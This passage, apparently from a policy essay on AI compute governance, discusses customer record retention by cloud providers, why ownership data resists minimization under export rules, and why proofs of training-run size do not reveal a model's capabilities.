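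Deleting records can also hurt customers. If a provider closes an account because of a failed identity check and then destroys the documents, the customer will find it harder to show that the check was wrong. This is a reason to keep the evidence until the time for an appeal has passed, and to let the customer keep a copy.

Ownership data is harder to minimize than payment or access data, because tracing ownership requires names. An investigator looking for front companies might notice that the same person is a director of four cloud customers in three countries, or that four companies share an address. Credentials that reveal only a country would hide these links. An investigator using a public register of owners, or an official with access to the names, could still find them, but someone could also misuse the stored names. Minimization therefore removes much less of the data needed for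 the 2026 export rule, which depends on who controls the customer, than of the data needed for the 2024 training report.

Even a perfect proof of a training run's size doesn't show what the model is for. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that after a government verifies that a developer used fewer than a given number of operations, it still has to work out separately whether the limit addresses the danger it is worried about. Two runs of 10^26 operations could produce a weather model and a model that finds flaws in power grids, and both developers would submit the same proof. A government that wants to know what a model can do needs somebody to test it, which depends more on the developer's cooperation than on the cloud provider's records.
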